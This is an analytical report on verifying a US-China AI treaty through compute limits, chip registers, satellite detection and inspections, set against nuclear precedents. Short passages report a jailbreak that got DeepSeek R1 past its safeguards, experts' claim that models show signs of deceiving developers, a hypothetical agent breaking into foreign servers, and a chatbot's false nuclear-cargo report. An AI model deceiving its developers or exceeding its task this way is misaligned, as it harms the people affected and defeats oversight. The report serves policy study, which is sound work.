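On 27 April 2026, a group of students in Washington tried to complete a treaty on this subject. *Students Learn Valuable Diplomacy Lessons In Arms Control Simulation* (Erath, 2026) describes the exercise, which Erath chaired for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group. Five teams, representing the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, received fictional instructions from their governments and a draft treaty that required humans to decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

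The draft let each country choose from a "menu" of ways to assure the others that it was complying. Some students liked this flexibility, while others thought it left too much room for cheating. The American team demanded strict verification because Congress would expect it, but it was also instructed to protect American industry from foreign inspectors. The Chinese team wanted to link the treaty to promises not to use nuclear weapons first. Near the end, someone proposed that each country be required to use several methods but could choose which ones. Others were interested, but the group reached no consensus, and the treaty was still unfinished after two and a half hours. Most of the students doubted that more time would have produced agreement.

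This is not evidence that real negotiations would fail over verification, because the organisers wrote the countries' positions and designed the exercise so that verification would cause trouble. The students had no intelligence services or weapons engineers to consult, and they were the first group to try the simulation. The exercise also could not test whether anything on the menu would detect a violation.

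A classroom exercise can still reveal weaknesses in a draft. The teams all accepted the principle of human control but disagreed about what would adequately prove it. The American instructions also included a conflict that a real delegation might well face, between a legislature that wants to inspect others and companies that don't want inspectors. Erath mentions no argument among the students about how AI works, although the format gave them little reason to have one.

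### Common ignorance and one-sided secrets

Most of the properties a treaty might limit involve both secrets, which give one rival an advantage, and gaps in knowledge, which affect both rivals because nobody can yet fill them.

| Property | What nobody can yet establish | What one side may know and hide |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The most a model could do with better tools and more attempts | Unpublished test results and private scaffolds |
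| Following instructions | How a model will act in situations nobody has tried | Past incidents and the quality of monitoring |
| Weapon autonomy | How complex software will behave in the confusion of battle | Which software a weapon carries |
| Nuclear command | How errors spread through many connected systems | Where the military uses AI, and for what |

The secrets in the right-hand column matter even inside one country. Examples that Anthropic left out of its public risk report led METR's reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could correct the public picture by publishing more, but neither Anthropic nor METR could fill the gaps in the middle column by disclosing what it knew.

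Cotra (2026), who works at METR, makes a similar distinction in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims on the subject are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. A separate problem is that companies know things about their own systems and practices that outside scientists don't. She wants investigators to publish as much evidence as possible so that companies and outsiders can develop common standards, including international ones.

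Washington and Beijing are probably about equally ignorant of what their models will do. Officials from either country who received full access to one of the other's models would have to use the same unreliable tests as its developer. Even if all the relevant experts worked for one government, they would struggle to write a limit on obedience or dangerous capability. So the lack of a common understanding between the two countries is not the main reason a treaty can't yet include one.

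Equal ignorance might make an agreement easier to reach, since neither side could be sure that a given test favoured the other. The Geneva experts of 1958 agreed when they had little data, and their agreement broke down once they had more. Agreement on a test of AI capability could break down in the same way as soon as a model that had passed the test did something its testers had thought it couldn't do.

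## What technical understanding do American and Chinese experts and officials share?

American and Chinese experts share most of their knowledge about AI models and most of the gaps in it. Engineers in the two countries build similar models by similar methods and read each other's papers. It is much less clear how much of this knowledge the officials who negotiate about AI have.

### Published methods and open models

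Nearly every leading language model in the United States and China is a transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Engineers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection, then use examples and rewards to make its answers more useful. Companies differ in the details, but a Chinese engineer would recognise most of what an American company does.

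Some Chinese companies have published enough for outsiders to check their figures. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model with a long technical report. The model used 37 billion weights to process each fragment of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion fragments. Training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment, roughly two to process the text and four to work out how to adjust the weight. So the total was about

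6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek also reported about 2.7 million hours of chip time. At full capacity, roughly 10^15 operations a second, the chips would perform about 9.7 × 10^24 operations in that time. DeepSeek would therefore have used about a third of their capacity, which is normal for a large training run. The two figures are consistent, although a company could invent consistent figures to mislead people.

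In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on a later model, R1, after outside scientists had reviewed it. One reviewer worked for the American company Hugging Face. In response to the reviewers' comments, DeepSeek's team added details about the model's training data and safety.

Anyone can download the weights of such open models. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran several DeepSeek models on its own servers. Its testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get past a model's safeguards. One version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. CAISI needed no treaty or invitation to run these tests, and Chinese scientists who doubted the result could repeat them on the same weights. They could not examine the best American models this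 way, because American companies keep the weights private.

Many of the researchers also trained in both countries. MacroPolo, an American research group, traced the careers of leading authors at a major AI conference in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 38 per cent had earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. The pattern may have changed since, but many people in American laboratories studied with people who now work for Chinese competitors.

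The best models from the two countries also perform similarly in at least one kind of test. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the AI talks, cites a ranking in which users compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. The top American model scored 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464, so users would prefer the American model about 55 per cent of the time. The ranking is weak evidence about harder work such as hacking or scientific research, where the gap could be larger.

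### What companies keep secret

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not publish the model's size, hardware, training compute or data sources. Other leading American companies have become similarly secretive about their weights, choice of training data and methods for training efficiently, and they can use a new model internally for months before outsiders hear of it. Chinese companies publish more, but DeepSeek did not release the text it trained V3 on.

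AI companies keep information about their models secret mainly because of competitors, but this also limits what both governments know. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested some American models before release under agreements with the companies. China requires companies to file generative AI services with regulators before offering them to the public, so Beijing probably has a more complete view of China's public chatbots than Washington has of American ones. The filing rules do not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

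A rival can learn something about a secret model from its answers. In September 2026, according to Huxiu, three American government agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If the accusation is right, those companies know a lot about how American models behave, even if they do not know how the Americans trained them.

Perry World House argues that AI's standards and testing practices are already partly public because AI began as a commercial technology, so governments could refer to them in an agreement more easily than to a classified programme. In 1958, comparable information about nuclear tests was mostly a state secret. Military AI programmes would still be harder to learn about than commercial ones.

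### Joint reports and expert dialogues

American and Chinese scientists have also written about AI risks together. Their most ambitious joint work is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit in Britain in 2023 and is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. China was among the more than 30 countries and international organisations that nominated people to its advisory panel. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, computer scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing, advised on the first edition.

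The report assesses published evidence and does not recommend policies. It settles some factual questions; the second edition, for instance, concludes that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will perform in use. But on the largest question, whether people might lose control of AI systems, the first edition recorded that some experts thought this implausible and others thought it likely. Scientists from both countries can therefore agree on what the evidence is and still disagree about how worried to be. The American government backed the first edition but not the second, as Bengio confirmed to *TIME*.

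The International Dialogues on AI Safety are smaller and take clearer positions. They began in October 2023, and Bengio, Yao, Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell have convened them. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" for AI systems. A system should not, for example, copy or improve itself without human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or deceive its developers. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants also made a factual claim, that some models already showed signs of deceiving their developers.

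These statements express priorities much more than findings, and most signatories were worried about AI before they arrived. Their agreement shows that the worry exists in both countries, but not how common it is in either. They also signed as individuals, so the red lines bind no government.

The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 covers only which safety problems to study first, and researchers who agree on that may still disagree about the answers. It came out of an April conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries. Zhang and Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, helped plan the conference, and researchers from the leading American companies took part. The participants agreed on a list of research problems in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems already in use. They argued that competitors can share some safety research without losing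 their advantage, much as rival aircraft makers share information about accidents.

### Joint tests without China

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of governments that does not include China, has run the same tests on the same models. It began work in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

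In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from the American company Meta. They tested its general knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and how often it made things up when answering from a given text. They found that small differences in method could change the scores, even though every institute tested the same model.

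The second exercise, in early 2025, covered ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. Testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open models to see whether the safeguards worked equally well in every language. Some of the differences came from the models, whose safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. Others came from the scoring. The institutes had both a language model and human speakers judge the answers, and the language model was more reliable in some languages than in others. A government that relied only on the automatic scores might have blamed the tested model for the judging model's mistake.

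In the third exercise, published in July 2025, the institutes tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The testers were more interested in their methods than in the models' scores. They found that they had to read the full record of an agent's actions, since a faulty tool, rather than a lack of ability, may cause an agent to fail.

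The United States did not take part in the second or third exercise, and China took part in none of the three, although the second included a test in Mandarin. The exercises still give some idea of what American and Chinese testers would encounter if they tried the same thing. Friendly governments with identical models needed detailed work to explain why their results differed, and unlike the American and Soviet seismologists in 1959, they had no reason to suspect one another of distorting the results.

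### The government talks

The two governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement.

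*AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street, argues that Beijing sent diplomats instead of engineers and scientists, which "greatly limited the substance of the dialogue". This criticism is partly fair, but according to Beijing, its delegation also included officials from the ministries responsible for science and industry, who may have known more about AI than the diplomats did.

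*Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use*, by Mathew Yeo and Hyeyoon Jeong in The Diplomat, gives a different explanation. The United States had already declared that people would make all critical decisions about using nuclear weapons, so China would get nothing new in return for making the same promise. American limits on chip sales gave China a further reason to hold out for concessions. Yeo and Jeong also say the two countries lacked "a common starting point", partly because they used AI differently. They thought a formal pact on human control of nuclear weapons was highly implausible.

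Biden and Xi nevertheless made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024. It does not refute Yeo and Jeong, because they had doubted a formal pact and this was a political statement. But the two presidents reached it without solving any technical problem, only six months after the Geneva meeting had ended without such a statement. A change in the leaders' aims explains this better than any new knowledge among their experts.

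The talks resumed under President Trump, who agreed with Xi to a new round on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former American officials told Chow that such talks could teach Washington about Chinese advances and weaknesses. Chinese officials presumably recognize this, which gives them a reason not to bring their best engineers.

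Economic officials now lead the two countries' talks on AI. On 20 September the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. They discussed AI during consultations on trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). An American official told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, that Bessent and Greer had the role because they were already "the point guys on China". Before the Beijing summit, R Street had objected to Bessent's role, saying the Treasury should not set technical norms for AI safety. It also opposed any binding agreement, whoever negotiated it.

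The dates do not show that a reported near-accident led to the September talks, though some people think it did. According to a CNN report that Huxiu describes, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot in spring 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board it when a senior analyst reread the report and saw that it was baseless. Huxiu links the incident to the talks because CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before the New York meeting. But Curi and Caputo had reported on 16 September that AI was on the agenda, and the two presidents had agreed in May to hold talks. Officials may, however, have known about the incident long before the public did.

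After their meeting in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that one aim was to agree on the main dangers, such as agents that escape control. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

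The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described an agreement on military AI the next day. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version would let an army automate a minor action, such as a drone strike on a single vehicle. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. It quotes Xi only as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The presidents may have agreed on more than Beijing announced, but there is no common text to show what they agreed.

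They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What the security experts proposed

Outside government, security specialists have worked on more exact rules. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, in which experts from rival countries talk without formally representing their governments. In September 2026, two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, each from their own country's perspective.

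Sisson would let only humans decide to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure, because an autonomous program might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the victim might be unable to tell whether the attack was ordered or accidental. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and health care. He wants the two governments to define "meaningful human control" together, because otherwise each could use the phrase to justify a different degree of autonomy.

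Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, which a government could use to explain that an operation was accidental or that it was still investigating. But AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) notes that Chinese officials did not answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that Chinese officers will not talk to Americans until their leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. Making the line faster and more secure would not necessarily make anyone more willing to answer it.

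The two specialists' proposals overlap on nuclear command systems, and neither proposal depends on a theory of how an AI model works. The American and Chinese governments have not publicly endorsed either one.

### Different words and different worries

The American and Chinese governments use different terms for AI when describing the September agreement. Trump's administration calls it "super intelligence", or SI. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use this term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout. The difference probably does little harm in a promise to talk, but it could matter more in a treaty, since many engineers use "superintelligence" only for a future system that far outperforms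 people.

The word "safety" causes a more serious difficulty. Mandarin uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety (preventing accidents) and security (protecting against enemies). Chinese regulators also use it for political control of what a model says. A 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee requires companies to test generative AI services with at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000. The bank must cover 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. American laboratories' safety tests are more likely to measure whether a model helps people make weapons or resists human control.

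So if officials follow Bessent's plan and exchange good practices for safety testing, they may first discover that they are talking about different tests. They would have to name the property they want to measure, such as a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, because a better English translation wouldn't resolve the difference. They could leave political content out. This looks possible because a second Chinese document, the AI safety framework that the same committee revised in September 2025, also covers loss of human control and help with biological and chemical weapons.

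American usage has changed as well. In 2025 the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials who avoid the word "safety" may still study the same dangers.

The two governments also rank the dangers differently. Lonergan notes that Beijing considers how AI might affect the Communist Party's hold on power as well as international security. Beijing shares Washington's concern about nuclear decisions, and warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could cause miscalculation and escalation. But when American AI companies called in September 2026 for slower development, the Chinese Foreign Ministry warned against "fear-mongering", as Curi and Caputo report. China also argues that other countries should not use AI safety as an excuse for technological barriers.

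Trump is no keener on slowing down. He has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), while Xi has stressed human control. On this question, many scientists and company heads, who want more caution, disagree with both governments, which do not want to fall behind. The AI experts who sign joint statements do not divide by nationality as the seismologists of 1959 did, but no government instructs them, and it is hard to know what they would say if one did.

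### More common ground than in 1958

American and Chinese AI researchers already have a large common technical basis compared with the Geneva experts of 1958, who had a single underground explosion to study. Researchers in both countries can download the same model, run the same test and compare results within days. They have also begun to write joint summaries of the evidence.

American and Chinese experts and officials share the most understanding of how models are built and trained. They share less understanding of how to measure them, partly because evaluations are unreliable no matter who runs them and partly because Chinese and American government testers have not taken part in a joint exercise. Seismologists in 1958 also lacked good measurements, but they agreed on what they were trying to detect.

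The scientists of 1958 had one clear advantage because their governments had sent them and then negotiated on the basis of their report. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has to act on the International AI Safety Report, and the United States did not back its second edition.

The evidence that technical knowledge fails to reach the negotiators is suggestive but not strong. Trade and finance officials lead the talks on both sides, although China's Foreign Ministry has an arms control department that also deals with AI. In the United States, several agencies share responsibility for AI and national security. But delegation leaders rarely know the most about the subject. Bessent can ask CAISI for advice, and Curi and Caputo mention possible meetings of lower-ranking officials after the New York talks, which technical staff could have attended. The two governments have also only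 promised to talk so far, which required little expertise.

The incident channel will require more shared understanding. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert. Huxiu reports that the two sides had not settled who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security, and that China does not want Washington to define the threshold alone.

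Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into a Chinese firm's servers but does no damage. The two governments would have to decide whether this counts as serious and how quickly Washington must report it, which are largely political choices. Beijing would also want to know whether someone had ordered the attack. Engineers from either country could often tell from the agent's instructions and the record of its actions, if the company were willing to show them to a foreign government.

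## Can limits on AI training be verified without understanding the models?

The main reply to the argument about missing knowledge is that inspectors could count the machines that train AI models without understanding how the models work. The SALT negotiators could not look inside Soviet missiles, so they limited silos and submarine tubes. An AI agreement could limit training compute, which depends on how many chips a developer has, how fast they are and how long they run, all of which an inspector can check.

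*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty that limits AI training by the amount of compute used. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which would have ruled out DeepSeek's V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The drafters would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose compute as a substitute because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. They acknowledge that the political will for such an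 agreement does not yet exist.

### The size of a large training run

Suppose a treaty set the limit at 10^26 FLOP. Many proposals use Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, as their unit of computing power. At best it performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but chips in a large group spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. A developer might get 40 per cent of the maximum, or about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run would then take

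10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so the developer would need about 29,000 chips for that long. An H100 draws 700 watts itself, and about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and cooling. The site would therefore draw

29,000 × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 40 megawatts,

roughly as much as 33,000 American homes. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $900 million.

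Newer chips make the site smaller. Nvidia rates its B200 at about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second. About 13,000 of them running at 40 per cent of that rate could finish the run in 100 days, and at 2 kilowatts each they would draw 26 megawatts. Developers can also train with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process twice as fast. If they got the full speed-up, the site would need only about 6,400 chips and 13 megawatts.

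Smaller data centres are harder to find from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can find most sites above about 10 megawatts if nobody is trying to hide them. The best clue is the cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs rows of tall cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt site fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

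The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single test. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program to find data centres in satellite images. It detected every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. But a satellite image may not show what kind of computing a site does, and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power around the clock.

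How hard a limit is to verify therefore depends heavily on its level. The table uses the same assumptions as the first example, with H100 chips running for 100 days.

| Limit on a training run | Chips needed | Electricity | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | Little that an ordinary commercial building lacks |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | Some cooling equipment, easy to mistake for something else |
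| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | Large cooling plant and a heavy electricity supply |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 400 megawatts | A site that uses as much power as a small city |

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, four of which set a compute limit above which training would be illegal. One sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The limits vary by a factor of 1,000 because they reflect different views of when AI's effects become dangerous. The limit chosen also determines whether inspectors would be looking for a site more like a power-hungry factory or a supermarket.

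### Declaring the chips

Verification would start with each government declaring its chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives each government 120 days to register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. In 2025 that many chips cost around $500,000, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The register lists the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers. The government updates it at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips stay on the register until inspectors certify their destruction, because someone might otherwise report working chips as scrap.

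Owners keep their chips, and large data centres stay where they are. Smaller groups of chips might have to move into a shared building that inspectors can watch, while their owners use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Arms control offers close precedents for declaring data centres. Under START I, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their long-range missiles were, and those sites were at least as sensitive as a data centre. A declaration also makes cheating easier to prove, because once a government has signed a list it says is complete, inspectors can establish a violation by finding one large site that isn't on it, whatever the chips there were doing.

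### Finding undeclared data centres

The IAEA's experience in Iraq shows why it is not enough to check only the sites a government declares. Until 1991 the agency's inspectors concentrated on declared nuclear facilities. Iraq ran part of its secret weapons programme in buildings next to the ones they visited, and the world learned how far the programme had advanced only after Iraq lost the Gulf War.

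Inspectors could record each chip made after a treaty came into force as it left the factory, and follow it to a declared data centre. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. China is building up its own supply chain, so inspectors would have to work in Chinese factories as well.

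Existing chips are a harder problem. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think further work could account for much of the remainder, but that around a million chips might still be missing. The training run in the example needs 29,000, about one in 700 of the world total. Inspectors relying on counting alone could rule out a hidden run of that size only if fewer than 29,000 chips were missing.

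But besides chips, a secret project would need a building, electricity, cooling and staff who keep quiet. Scher and colleagues would combine satellite images with sales records, electricity data, interviews with technicians and rewards for whistleblowers. They suggest visiting aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre. In their timetable, inspectors begin monitoring sites with more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by the tenth day and those with more than 100 by the hundredth. The timetable allows two years for the smallest groups of chips that the draft covers.

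This timetable looks optimistic if a country wants to hide something. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and these chips are missing from normal sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out if a country actively conceals them, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide. They consider finding undeclared sites the part of verification most likely to fail, and say existing proposals focus more on controlling the sites that inspectors already know about.

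Knowledge of AI models would help very little in finding secret training sites. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. In three of the four countries where the IAEA investigated secret nuclear facilities, it learned of them mainly from national intelligence agencies (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

### Checking that declared chips are in place

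Inspectors also have to check that declared chips have not gone elsewhere. They can pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask the owner to show them those chips, rather than look at every one.

Suppose a country declares a million chips and has secretly moved 29,000 of them. Each random check then has a 97.1 per cent chance of finding the chip where it should be. If a share s of the chips is missing, the chance that n checks find at least one gap is

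1 − (1 − s)^n.

If each check has a 2.9 per cent chance of discovering that chips are missing, 79 independent checks give a 90 per cent chance of discovering it, and 158 give a 99 per cent chance.

Checking chips against a register works well because a large training run needs so many chips that inspectors would easily notice if they were missing. But the check doesn't cover chips that were never registered. Inspectors also have to be sure that a serial number belongs to the chip in front of them, so the markings must be hard to copy.

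Between visits, a chip's response time could help show where it is. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the computer times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 3,000 kilometres in a hundredth of a second. If the reply arrives within that time, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Several dozen such computers around the world could narrow down the location for less than a million dollars over several years, according to estimates cited in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The method could show that a chip has not left for another continent, but not which building it is in.

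### Checking what the chips computed

A chip could be used in an illegal training run even if it is where its owner declared it to be. Most chips in a data centre do legal work, such as answering users' questions with a finished model, so inspectors need to distinguish that work from training.

Electricity use is a rough sign of AI training, since a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, but other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, can look similar. Programs that combine power readings with measurements of network traffic and memory use have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Ansari stresses that the users in these tests were cooperative, and that nobody has systematically tested such programs against an owner who tries to disguise the work. Training a model is also becoming harder to distinguish from running one, because developers now often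 train a model by having it attempt many tasks and rewarding the good attempts, so part of the training consists of running the model.

Inspectors could test a developer's account of a declared training run by repeating a small part of it, without knowing what any of the model's weights mean. In a scheme that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, the chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights and record a short digital fingerprint of it. The developer would later give inspectors the training data, the code and the saved copies. The inspectors would choose one copy at random, continue the training from there on a computer that both sides trust, and see whether they arrived at the next copy.

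The test shows that the declared calculation took place, but the same chips might also have done other work. Inspectors would have to add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time. This is difficult because even an honest developer may use only a third of its chips' capacity, as DeepSeek did with V3. No one has yet produced a version of Shavit's scheme that is both provably secure and efficient enough for the largest runs.

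Scher and colleagues would therefore begin with simpler methods. Inspectors would stay at the data centres, with cameras and power meters. They could also limit how fast the chips exchange data, since 2025 training methods need much faster connections than running a finished model does. This limit might not work for long, because small companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, using computers on different continents.

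If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what it is computing. Koopmanschap and Barten think the problem of known data centres can be solved only because this last resort exists. But shutting down data centres would be expensive, and a government whose companies had to do it might well leave the treaty.

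### When the numbers do not match

Inspectors would eventually find something that did not match the declarations. The cause might be innocent, such as a miscopied serial number or a large electricity bill from a cryptocurrency mine, so they would first ask for an explanation, and the answer can itself be revealing. When the IAEA asked Syria about some suspicious material, Syria said it was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but according to Baker, the shipping documents listed its purpose as filtering acid.

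If the explanation did not satisfy them, they could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

But every challenge inspection needs the consent of all members of an executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. The Soviet delegation wanted a similar veto in 1958, and the Western scientists objected. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives governments no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) notes that no government has ever requested one. If the United States or China blocked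 an inspection, the other would at least become more suspicious, and both would still have their satellites and spies.

Governments would then have to decide what they are willing to do about a violation. The drafters mention diplomatic pressure, sanctions and, if those fail, other ways to disrupt a dangerous project. Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider the response, or how Washington and Beijing would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Engineers can supply better evidence for such decisions, but even clear evidence may not bring a quick admission. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was visible to American satellites for six years before Moscow admitted that it broke the ABM Treaty.

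### Baker's comparison with nuclear verification

Baker reviewed how governments had verified agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, American nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union and later Russia, and nuclear test bans. He asked whether AI would pose problems that nuclear inspectors had never overcome, considering only training on large numbers of specialised chips. He did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI.

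The strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failure. That is encouraging, but some violations may have gone undetected, and few governments seem to have seriously tested these systems. The United States did catch Russia developing a missile banned by the 1987 treaty, but accused it only about five years after the work began. Weaker systems did fail, as in Iraq.

Baker also estimated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. He used a deliberately pessimistic figure of 2.5 billion AI chips in the world, of which a violator would need between 10,000 and 100,000. Inspectors would then have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation. By his rough estimate, the IAEA already examines about 140,000 items a year, as well as 25,000 seals. The workload would be similar in scale to the IAEA's, even if his figures are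 several times too high or too low.

He concludes that the foreseeable difficulties could be reduced to a level that governments managed in the nuclear case, but only with preparation. Researchers have to develop affordable and secure ways to check what a chip has done without exposing its owner's secrets, and governments have to set up an early, incomplete verification system whose powers they can quickly extend.

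He bases the second condition on how nuclear inspections grew. The IAEA began with research reactors, expanded to all declared nuclear facilities, and started looking for secret ones only after Iraq's were discovered. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. Governments accepted more intrusive inspections more easily once they were used to modest ones.

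Neither preparation was complete by late 2026. The United States and China had agreed to talk and to report incidents, but they had no verification system to extend. People who cite Baker as evidence that AI agreements can be verified often leave out how much his conclusion depends on unfinished work.

### What exists and what is only proposed

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester in Britain, examined 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and judged how close each was to being usable. He relied on published work, so companies or intelligence agencies may be further along than he knew. The table groups some of his examples.

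| State of development in April 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| In use for other purposes | Visits to data centres, electricity meters, cloud companies' billing records, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no new science | Location checks by signal delay, a register of chips, recognising training that someone has tried to disguise |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip in a way its owner can't alter, proving what a training run consisted of, off-switches built into chips |
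| Only an idea | Chips that start a large training run only after several governments have approved it |

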